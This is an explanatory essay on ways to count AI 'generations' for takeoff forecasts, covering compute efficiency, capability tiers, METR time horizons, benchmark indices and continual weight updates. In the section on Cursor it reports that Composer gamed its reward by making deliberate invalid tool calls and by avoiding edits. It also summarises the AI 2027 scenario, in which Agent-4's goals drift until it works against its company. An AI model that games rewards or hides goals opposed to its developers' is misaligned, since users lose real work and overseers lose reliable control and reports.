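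In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* studied 231 models and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved every eight months. Two other estimates, listed in a critical essay from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, seemed to agree, with halving times of six and seven and a half months. One of them was a guess by Anthropic's Amodei.

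More recent estimates no longer agree. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. They estimated how much ability extra compute adds by comparing Llama models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, got a much higher figure by looking at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any earlier model. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that the result depends mostly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model of similar ability looks like a big advance.

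Two groups ran experiments instead. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small networks with old and new designs and extrapolated to larger ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined a typical model recipe and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews most of this work and ends with its author's best guess, which also covers post-training.

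| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3×; later data widened it to 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× around an overall guess of 20× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | not given |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
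| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The narrow range in the fifth row covers only statistical noise in a small experiment. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per run, tested their models on fairly easy questions and left out synthetic data. They found that better data had improved efficiency 12-fold over the six years and better model recipes only 3.7-fold. They add that new recipes probably helped most by keeping very large runs from failing, a benefit that appears in effective compute as growth in hardware.

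If physical compute grows fivefold a year, Epoch AI's latest range of 2× to 50× for yearly software progress gives a g of 1 to 2.4. A 100-fold jump then takes 24 months at the low end of the range, 14 at the central guess and 10 at the high end. If AI makes software progress ten times faster, those intervals shrink to 6.5 months, 2.2 months and 41 days. The ratio of the longest interval to the shortest rises from 2.4 to nearly five, because AI multiplies the software term, which researchers know least about.

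The uncertainty affects past generations as well. Ho and colleagues suggest "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" as a unit that people who have used both models can picture. One jump is about 1.05 points on their ability scale, on which the frontier has been gaining 0.55 points a year. At their average conversion rate, a jump equals 2.7 OOMs of effective compute, but the rates for individual Llama families give anything from 2.3 to 3.8. If a generation is a 100-fold increase, GPT-5 could therefore be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.9 generations ahead of GPT-4.

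### Gains that depend on scale

All these conversions assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found that this is false for the most important advance of the period, the change from older language networks called LSTMs to transformers. In their experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. They extrapolated that the ratio was about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. Most of the other changes they tested had small effects that did not grow with scale.

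They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012 when extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, compared with 22,000-fold in Epoch AI's earlier work. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long because, as Epoch AI points out, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP and the conclusions extend to about 10^23.

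If the result holds, g depends on which old algorithm a forecaster uses as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers with the same design, each using more compute than the last. The design has several specialised sub-networks, only some of which work on any given input. Compared with LSTMs, these models' efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year with no change in design, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so their efficiency does not grow. If physical compute rises 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, the same models take 29 months to make a 100-fold jump in effective compute by the first comparison and 39 months by the second.

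This is a particular problem for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion in the strict sense, in which hardware stays constant, because developers could no longer gain from running a good algorithm at a larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that, with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency has doubled about every 13 months instead of every eight, and far more slowly excluding the arrival of the transformer. If software progress were ten times faster and hardware did not grow, a 100-fold jump would take almost nine months starting from the 13-month doubling time and a little over five starting from the eight-month one.

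Better data may get around the problem. Epoch AI's review notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that data contributed more to the improvement than scale did. It is unknown how much AI researchers could improve capabilities this way on fixed hardware.

### Post-training and distillation

None of the estimates captures post-training well, because companies publish little about how much compute they spend on it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, gained roughly tenfold in effective compute on science and mathematics benchmarks. On a log scale, this technique alone would account for half of a 100-fold generation, or more than one and a half fourfold generations. But a model that is much better at mathematics may have improved far less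 at other work, and reasoning also makes each answer more expensive. A forecaster has to choose which tasks count before applying the tenfold figure to the best model as a whole.

Distillation causes a different problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of its training compute. By the usual definition this is a 33-fold gain in efficiency, enough for two fourfold generations, yet DistilBERT is slightly worse than BERT. Distillation helps anyone who wants a cheap model, but it doesn't let a developer with the same compute train something better than the original model. Ho and colleagues therefore leave distilled models out of their estimate. Outsiders can't always do that for frontier models. According to Epoch AI's review, there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly a distillation of GPT-4.5.

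### Whether equal jumps bring equal gains

People who count generations in effective compute usually hope that each will bring a similar gain in ability. GPT-4.5 is a reason to doubt this. Many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and it added to doubts about whether larger pretraining runs were still worth the money. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it scored 2.09, compared with 1.60 for the original GPT-4. The much smaller o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason, had already reached 2.16. GPT-5 then scored 2.65 without a fully retrained base. Its gain over GPT-4.5 was bigger than GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4, even though it owed less to a larger pretraining run.

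In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute makes an AI about 1.2 standard deviations better within the range of human ability in a profession, and also lets three times as many copies run 1.25 times as fast. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone three above it ranks about 2,700th. By this estimate, a generation defined as a 100-fold jump would add 2.4 standard deviations, and one defined as a fourfold jump would add about 0.7.

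His main evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams with known human scores. GPT-4's gains ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.9 on a calculus exam, and averaged 1.2 over the five results he lists. He estimates the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 OOMs, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per OOM. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 also improved by about one standard deviation at each step on programming and mathematics contests, and OpenAI says o3 used ten times as much compute as o1.

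Other comparisons give higher figures. The link between brain size and IQ in humans suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM, and the training of AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, suggests 2 to 4. Greenblatt gives the brain comparison less weight than the record of language models, and puts his estimate at a bit above one standard deviation, with huge error bars.

Even if he is right, the gains are equal only when measured in standard deviations. An improvement of 1.2 standard deviations takes someone at the median of that profession from 1,000,000th place to about 230,000th, a fourfold improvement in rank, but takes the person in 2,700th place to about 27th, a hundredfold improvement. Greenblatt thinks rank may be the better measure around the level of the best humans, with each OOM improving it about 20-fold, and that standard deviations work better above that level. He also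 expects that in some fields, being far better than the best human would bring little further benefit.

Greenblatt's median forecast is 6 orders of magnitude of progress in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. That equals three 100-fold generations or ten fourfold ones, for a total gain of about seven standard deviations. Greenblatt, however, uses "generation" to mean a newly trained model, and he expects the company would have to shorten its training runs to fit enough new models into the year.

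## A generation as a named capability tier

Under the capability criterion, a new generation begins when a system first meets a stated description of ability, regardless of how the developer achieved it. A new base model, post-training, or better scaffolding around unchanged weights can each begin a generation, but a huge pretraining run does not if the resulting system falls just short of the description.

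Defining generations by capability tier suits takeoff forecasts because forecasters want to know when AI can take over AI research. A tier such as "superhuman coder" is a step towards that, whereas a tenfold increase in effective compute is only a reason to expect such a step. Outsiders can also apply the criterion without knowing how a company trained its model. But people have to choose the tiers and judge when a system has reached one.

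### The tiers of the AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland use four tiers in their *Takeoff Forecast*:

- A **superhuman coder** does the coding in AI research, such as programming experiments, but need not be good at choosing them. With 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 agents for every human researcher it has, and they must on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder.
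- A **superhuman AI researcher** meets the same standards of speed and number for the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including the choice of experiments.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is as fast and as numerous, but much more skilled. On a logarithmic scale, it is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one. If the best researcher is worth three median ones, the AI is worth nine of the best.
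- An **artificial superintelligence** has a similar lead in every cognitive task, measured against the best and the median professional in each field.

The forecast assumes that the first tier arrives in March 2027 and estimates the three gaps that follow. For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would take to cross it without AI help or extra hardware. They then estimate the progress multiplier at the start and end of the gap, and simulate how long the crossing takes as the multiplier rises between those values.

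For the first gap, the human-only time depends on what a superhuman coder still lacks. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that it lacks nothing and is already a superhuman AI researcher. If it only needs training on the right kinds of task, they expect that to take about two years, or five if the training uses much more compute. They also allow about five years if it needs a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data. If there is a gap, their overall median is four years.

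They extrapolate the second gap from the growth of accumulated research. They assume that an AI matching the company's median researcher takes ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and that a superhuman AI researcher takes 15 years' worth, or 1.5 times as much. The gap to the next tier is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so accumulated research must grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, which takes about 19 more years' worth. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the superhuman AI researcher took 20 years' worth of research, the same formula would give 60 more years' worth.

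The multipliers also involve a lot of guesswork. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the separate ways cheap, fast coding might speed up research and multiply them together to get 5.8 for a superhuman coder, which they lower to 5. The same approach gives 417 for a superhuman AI researcher. They consider that too high and use 25, which is close to two survey-based estimates. The tenfold rise to 250 at the next tier comes from a survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The survey asked about research taste, which is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. The median answer was that a company would make progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the research taste of its best researcher rather than its median one. Two such steps multiply progress by about ten.

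| Tier | Human-only time to next tier (80% range) | Progress multiplier | Median date | 80% range for date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 | March 2027 | fixed by assumption |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
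| Artificial superintelligence | not applicable | 2,000 | April 2028 | June 2027 to beyond 2100 |

A short formula comes close to the simulation's medians. If H is the human-only time, and the multiplier rises exponentially from a to b as the work proceeds, then

calendar time = H × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

For the first gap, this is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5, or 0.40 years. The second and third gaps are 0.30 and 0.16 years. The simulation gives medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. Its first median is lower than the calculated 0.40 because the simulation includes the 15% chance that there is no gap.

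These three intervals add up to about nine months, but the median date for artificial superintelligence is 13 months after March 2027. The median date is later because each interval has some chance of lasting years or decades, and one long interval is enough to delay the last tier. Estimating the last interval by subtracting one median date from the next therefore gives five months, while the median forecast for that interval is two months.

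Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch expected longer gaps. Four of them put the first gap at 0.55 years, and three put the second at one year, over three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure. All of them used the same tiers, so the disagreement is about the pace of progress, not what counts as a generation.

### Tiers tied to effective compute

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, released the *AI Futures Model*. It replaced both this method and the separate forecast of when the first tier would arrive. The model simulates AI progress continuously from the present, and the tiers are points on the resulting curve.

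The first of them is the Automated Coder, a tier slightly weaker than the superhuman coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. To place it on the curve, the model uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The forecaster estimates how time horizons grow with effective compute and guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Together, these give the effective compute at which the tier begins. The simulation then calculates when a company will reach that level, accounting for limits on compute growth and for the help that AI gives to research.

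After that, research taste matters most. The model's superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. The later tiers are the superintelligent AI researcher; Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; and artificial superintelligence.

The new model predicted the superhuman coder in 2032, while the old one had predicted it in 2027 or 2028. Most of the change came from better modeling of how AI speeds up research before full automation, and less from new evidence. Lifland also expected a slower takeoff. After adjusting the model's output for factors it omits, he gave a 30% chance that artificial superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

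The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Time horizons had grown faster than they expected, but Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of what the tier requires, though its description stayed the same. He had thought that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human three years, and he now thought one year would be enough. That is 1.6 fewer doublings, so at his estimate of four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

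In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reduced their reliance on time horizons, because it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The update also began to account for retraining time, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

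The largest change came in November. The new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Lifland and colleagues derived the 1.7-fold speedup of AI progress due to AI. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of so large a speedup by then had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the superhuman AI researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029. The headline tier had also changed since April, from the Automated Coder to the more advanced superhuman AI researcher, so comparing the headline dates alone would understate how far the forecasts had moved.

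To get a date from the METR result, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028. The filtered result deserves some caution because it depends on futures that were very unlikely under the model, and Lifland and colleagues don't yet know why the model was wrong.

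The evidence behind it is also hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic probably increased the compute it uses for experiments, which could explain about as much of the acceleration as help from AI does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he finds the shift to earlier dates reasonable.

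### When a system has reached a tier

Under the current definitions, AI reaches the "superhuman AI researcher" tier when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The test for an Automated Coder is a similar hypothetical choice involving the company's software engineers. This is easier to picture than the 2025 standard of 30 agents per researcher working at 30 times human speed, but it's a different test, so the tier called "superhuman AI researcher" in 2026 may begin earlier or later than the 2025 tier of the same name.

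No company has to make this choice, but it can ask its staff about a smaller one. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. He calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 in researchers' own work. Anthropic's staff have reported speedups of up to 12 in informal polls. He calculates that even a speedup of 7 would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models, and he doubts its researchers would accept that. If answers vary this much, two observers could disagree by many months about when a tier began.

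Tests of the models also leave room for disagreement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities from these tests alone. METR concluded from all the available evidence that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

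The older definitions raise another problem because they depend on how many agents a company's compute can run. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and an AI that codes well enough and fast enough, but 5% of the company's compute can run only 15,000 agents instead of the required 30,000. If the company doubles its compute, the same weights become a superhuman coder. A competitor with fewer chips could run an identical copy that doesn't qualify. Kokotajlo and Lifland count the researchers a company would have had without automation, so dismissing staff doesn't lower the number of agents required.

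### Unequal tiers, skipped tiers and crowded ones

The gaps between tiers can differ greatly in size. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, crossing the third gap takes 24 times as much human-only research as crossing the first. A forecaster who says that AI advanced by one generation could mean four years of human-only research or 95 years.

The gaps between tiers are less unequal when measured relative to the research already done. On their median figures, accumulated research grows from about 11 years' worth at the superhuman coder to 15, 34 and 129 years' worth at the later tiers, which are increases by factors of 1.4, 2.3 and 3.8. The last factor is little more than a guess, because the range for that gap is 2.4 to a million years.

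A single model can also cross two tiers at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher, because people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for AI. If research taste turns out to be easier than expected, coding might be the last missing skill, and both tiers would begin on the same day. Counting tiers would then give two generations with no time between them, while counting systems would give one. Counting tiers is better for measuring how far AI has come, and counting systems is better for estimating how many times a company will have to check a new model.

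More often, many models will fall between two tiers. In September, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but probably could not fully automate AI research. Mythos 5.2 therefore did not begin the superhuman AI researcher tier. Neither had Mythos 5, so a substantial advance within a few months added no generation at that level. The lists also have no tier below the superhuman or automated coder. Lifland and colleagues still treated the Automated Coder as a future event in August 2026, so by their list there was no new generation between GPT-2 and the models of that summer.

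Adding lower tiers would help, but a deeper problem is that some tiers have no fixed order. Coding is part of AI research, so a superhuman coder cannot arrive later than a superhuman AI researcher. But a superintelligent AI researcher could arrive before or after TED-AI. One system could be far better than any human at AI research but mediocre at law, while another could match the top experts in every field without surpassing them in any. Forecasters would have to choose which of the two to call the later generation.

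Tadepalli's main objection to the November forecast is of this kind. Lifland and colleagues' model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research, so faster research brings both closer. Tadepalli points out that people with longer timelines usually deny this, because experts in other fields have skills that AI may need outside data to learn. If they are right, a company could pass through the research tiers in months and then wait years for TED-AI. METR's report covers the automation of AI research but not the step to TED-AI.

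### Equal steps in time horizon

A variant of the criterion replaces named tiers with equal steps on a continuous scale. This avoids gaps of unknown size between generations and lets forecasters count past generations too. The most familiar scale is METR's time horizon, where the natural step is a doubling.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates that used 228 tasks instead of 170. The length of a generation depends both on the tasks and on the period over which one measures the trend:

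| Trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Time for a tenfold increase, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 21 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 14 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 months |

The new estimate for the whole period uses old results for models from before 2023. If a generation is one doubling, a year contains about two generations on the long trend and four on the most recent one.

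The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any one model's horizon. The pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, every model's horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, which is more than one doubling. METR had measured human times for only five of the new set's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

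This makes it hard to say whether a particular release begins a new generation. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. That looks like between one and two doublings. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the Opus 4.5 figure were exact, the newer model could be anywhere from zero to three full doublings ahead. The interval is so wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the abilities that matter for AI research had become even harder to measure.

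Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In METR's new estimates, the original GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of an hour, so the trend since 2023 covers this easier range, which may partly explain why it looks so fast.

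The count also depends on the kind of work. In a post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, so the same model is five to seven doublings behind its level in software. A forecaster interested in automating research can reasonably use the software figure, but it doesn't describe the model as a whole.

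The scale may stop working as AI improves. An AI that could do a task of any length as well as people can would have an infinite time horizon. If AI reaches that point by a definite date, the horizon must double infinitely many times before then. A forecaster who counts each doubling as a generation would then see generations arrive faster and faster without limit, even if the underlying ability rose at a steady pace. Forecasts can depend heavily on how soon the doublings start to shorten. According to METR's post, one parameter for this in the AI Futures Model can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

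### Equal steps on a capabilities index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, much like the one Ho and colleagues built. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues took the frontier to be at 161 points and rising by 15 a year. At that rate, a generation of 15 points would last a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic has gained points about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. If the frontier as a whole sped up to 30 points a year, a generation would last six months.

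Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra's four-point lead over Sol, the earlier OpenAI model, is about three months' progress at 15 points a year. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on the software engineering version it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The software version is probably more relevant to a takeoff forecast, and Astra did not advance the frontier there.

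Small steps on the index are no more reliable than small steps in time horizon. By 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The two-point difference from Lee's figure for the same model equals about seven weeks of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method that gives better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between models. The method would help determine whether one model is a step ahead of another, but not how big a step should be.

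In the AI Futures Model, Lifland and colleagues assume that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. Counting generations in equal steps on the index therefore gives the same result in their model as counting equal jumps in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Davidson and Houlden estimate it recently has, a 100-fold jump adds 30 points and a fourfold jump adds nine.

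A high score also doesn't establish that a model has reached a tier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

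## A generation as any weight update

Under the weight-update criterion, every changed checkpoint that a developer puts into use counts as a new generation, whatever the size or purpose of the change, so an overnight update that corrects one unwanted behavior counts as much as a new base model.

### Which updates count

Forecasters could even count every weight update as a new generation. In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, then a program called the optimiser changes the weights slightly. Suppose a pretraining run processes 20 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in batches of 20 million. That takes a million steps, so a 100-day run would produce a new generation about every nine seconds, and almost none of these networks would ever be used for any work.

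Counting saved checkpoints is not much better. Developers save copies partly so they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. A company that saves every hour gets 2,400 generations from those 100 days, and one that saves every day gets 100, even if both end up with the same model.

Counting only the checkpoints that someone puts into use avoids this problem, and a model can't affect users or speed up research until it runs. Restoring the previous checkpoint after a bad update doesn't begin a new generation, because the old tests still apply to the old weights. Rounding the weights to make a model cheaper to run does begin one, because rounding can change the model's behaviour even though the model has learned nothing new. If a company keeps a separate copy for each of 1,000 customers and updates them all daily, it makes more sense to follow one copy and count one generation a day than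 to count 1,000.

The best argument for this criterion is that any change to a model's weights can change its behaviour, so earlier test results don't strictly apply to the updated model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a deployed model keep learning is the loss of certification, rather than the computing time. After its release, a model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and, increasingly, approval from an outside body, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. Most updates probably change little, but a developer can't confirm that without testing again.

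The same paper proposes a way for a model to update its own weights without changing the released file, which stores them in rounded form. Each update still starts a new generation because the weights in use have changed, but someone comparing only the released files would find no difference.

### Agent-2 and training without an end

The main forecasting example comes from *AI 2027*. In January 2027 the scenario's fictional leading company, OpenBrain, is post-training Agent-2, a model designed never to finish training. Agent-2 trains almost continuously on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks. Every day OpenBrain updates the model's weights to a new version, trained on data that the previous day's version generated. By March, three huge datacenters full of Agent-2 copies are producing training data, and two more are updating the weights.

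Each version therefore helps make its successor, and the feedback loop takes a day. With a chain of fresh 100-day pretraining runs, each loop would take more than three months. The model's name stays the same until OpenBrain adds two algorithmic breakthroughs in March and calls the result Agent-3.

In June, OpenBrain stops starting giant training runs. With a progress multiplier of 10 and only normal growth in chips, overall AI progress is about five times as fast as before. Compute has become the bottleneck, and OpenBrain decides to use it for near-continuous reinforcement learning on its existing model.

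If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, a daily update at that pace adds about 3%. The difference between two consecutive versions is easy to miss, but six weeks of such updates multiply effective compute by four.

Frequent updates also make testing harder. OpenBrain's safety team needs months to learn Agent-3's strengths and weaknesses, and if the weights change daily meanwhile, the early results describe a model that nobody uses any more. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, which is dishonest in some ways but not hostile, and its goals shift gradually during training until it works against the company. Counting updates would include every step of that shift but would not identify any of them as important.

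### Products that change within hours

Some real products already update faster than Agent-2. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on users' reactions. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when a user rejects one and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

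0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

This kind of training needs data from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to serve the new model to users before it can calculate the next update. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data takes one and a half to two hours, which allows 12 to 16 generations a day. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls Cursor's approach the first successful use of online reinforcement learning to improve a service already in use.

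The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. That is useful to programmers, but it is a modest result for what may have been many generations.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns them into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint, including on its own benchmark of programming tasks, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse.

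The company also compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. With the new training, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster.

Composer also learned two unwanted ways to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor's staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

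Version numbers reveal little about how a model's weights were updated. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor made Composer 2 from the published weights of Kimi 2.5, another developer's model, by further pretraining on code and then reinforcement learning. Cursor used the same recipe for Composer 2.5, so it pretrained neither version from scratch. If a model's weights were updated every five hours for a year, the weight-update criterion would count about 1,750 generations.

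xAI's Grok 4.20 has a slower schedule. According to Aigazine, xAI updates it weekly, using feedback from users, and compares versions in live tests before each release. Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026) reports that developers asked whether the same prompt would still give consistent results from one week to the next, and that xAI had not yet explained how it numbers the weekly versions. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a particular week's update changed the weights.

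### Continual learning in late 2026

These products are still exceptions. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, describes language models as largely static after deployment, with knowledge that stops at a fixed date. Continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge and skills after deployment, remains a research problem. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, where training on something new damages what the network learned earlier. The paper proposes a separate "sleep" phase for adding new facts to a model's weights.

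Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed have a commercial interest in that claim, because they founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

Updating a model's weights successfully many times is harder than doing it once, because each update acts on weights that earlier updates have already changed. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this by training a model on 20 facts, one after another, and checking whether it can still use every earlier fact. Checking all the facts learned so far after each new one takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 checks. Doubling the number of facts would roughly quadruple the number of checks.

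*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several ways to keep a model up to date. Methods that only rewrite the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Online reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, handled changing facts best, though it was sensitive to unreliable rewards. These results give some support to OpenBrain's approach, and Composer's tricks illustrate what bad rewards can do.

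Cursor's updates also have a narrower aim than Agent-2's. They adjust a model's behavior in one kind of work, where many users react quickly. The evidence so far shows that a company can replace a model's weights several times a day, but not that a frontier model can keep gaining broad research ability this way for months without losing other skills.

### What the number of updates measures

If any weight update counts as a new generation, the number of generations is a poor measure of progress. Cursor's Tab model can go through about three times as many generations a day as its Composer model, although Composer does more demanding work. Tab's cycle is shorter because programmers accept or reject its suggestions almost at once, while a reaction to Composer's work may take up to an hour.

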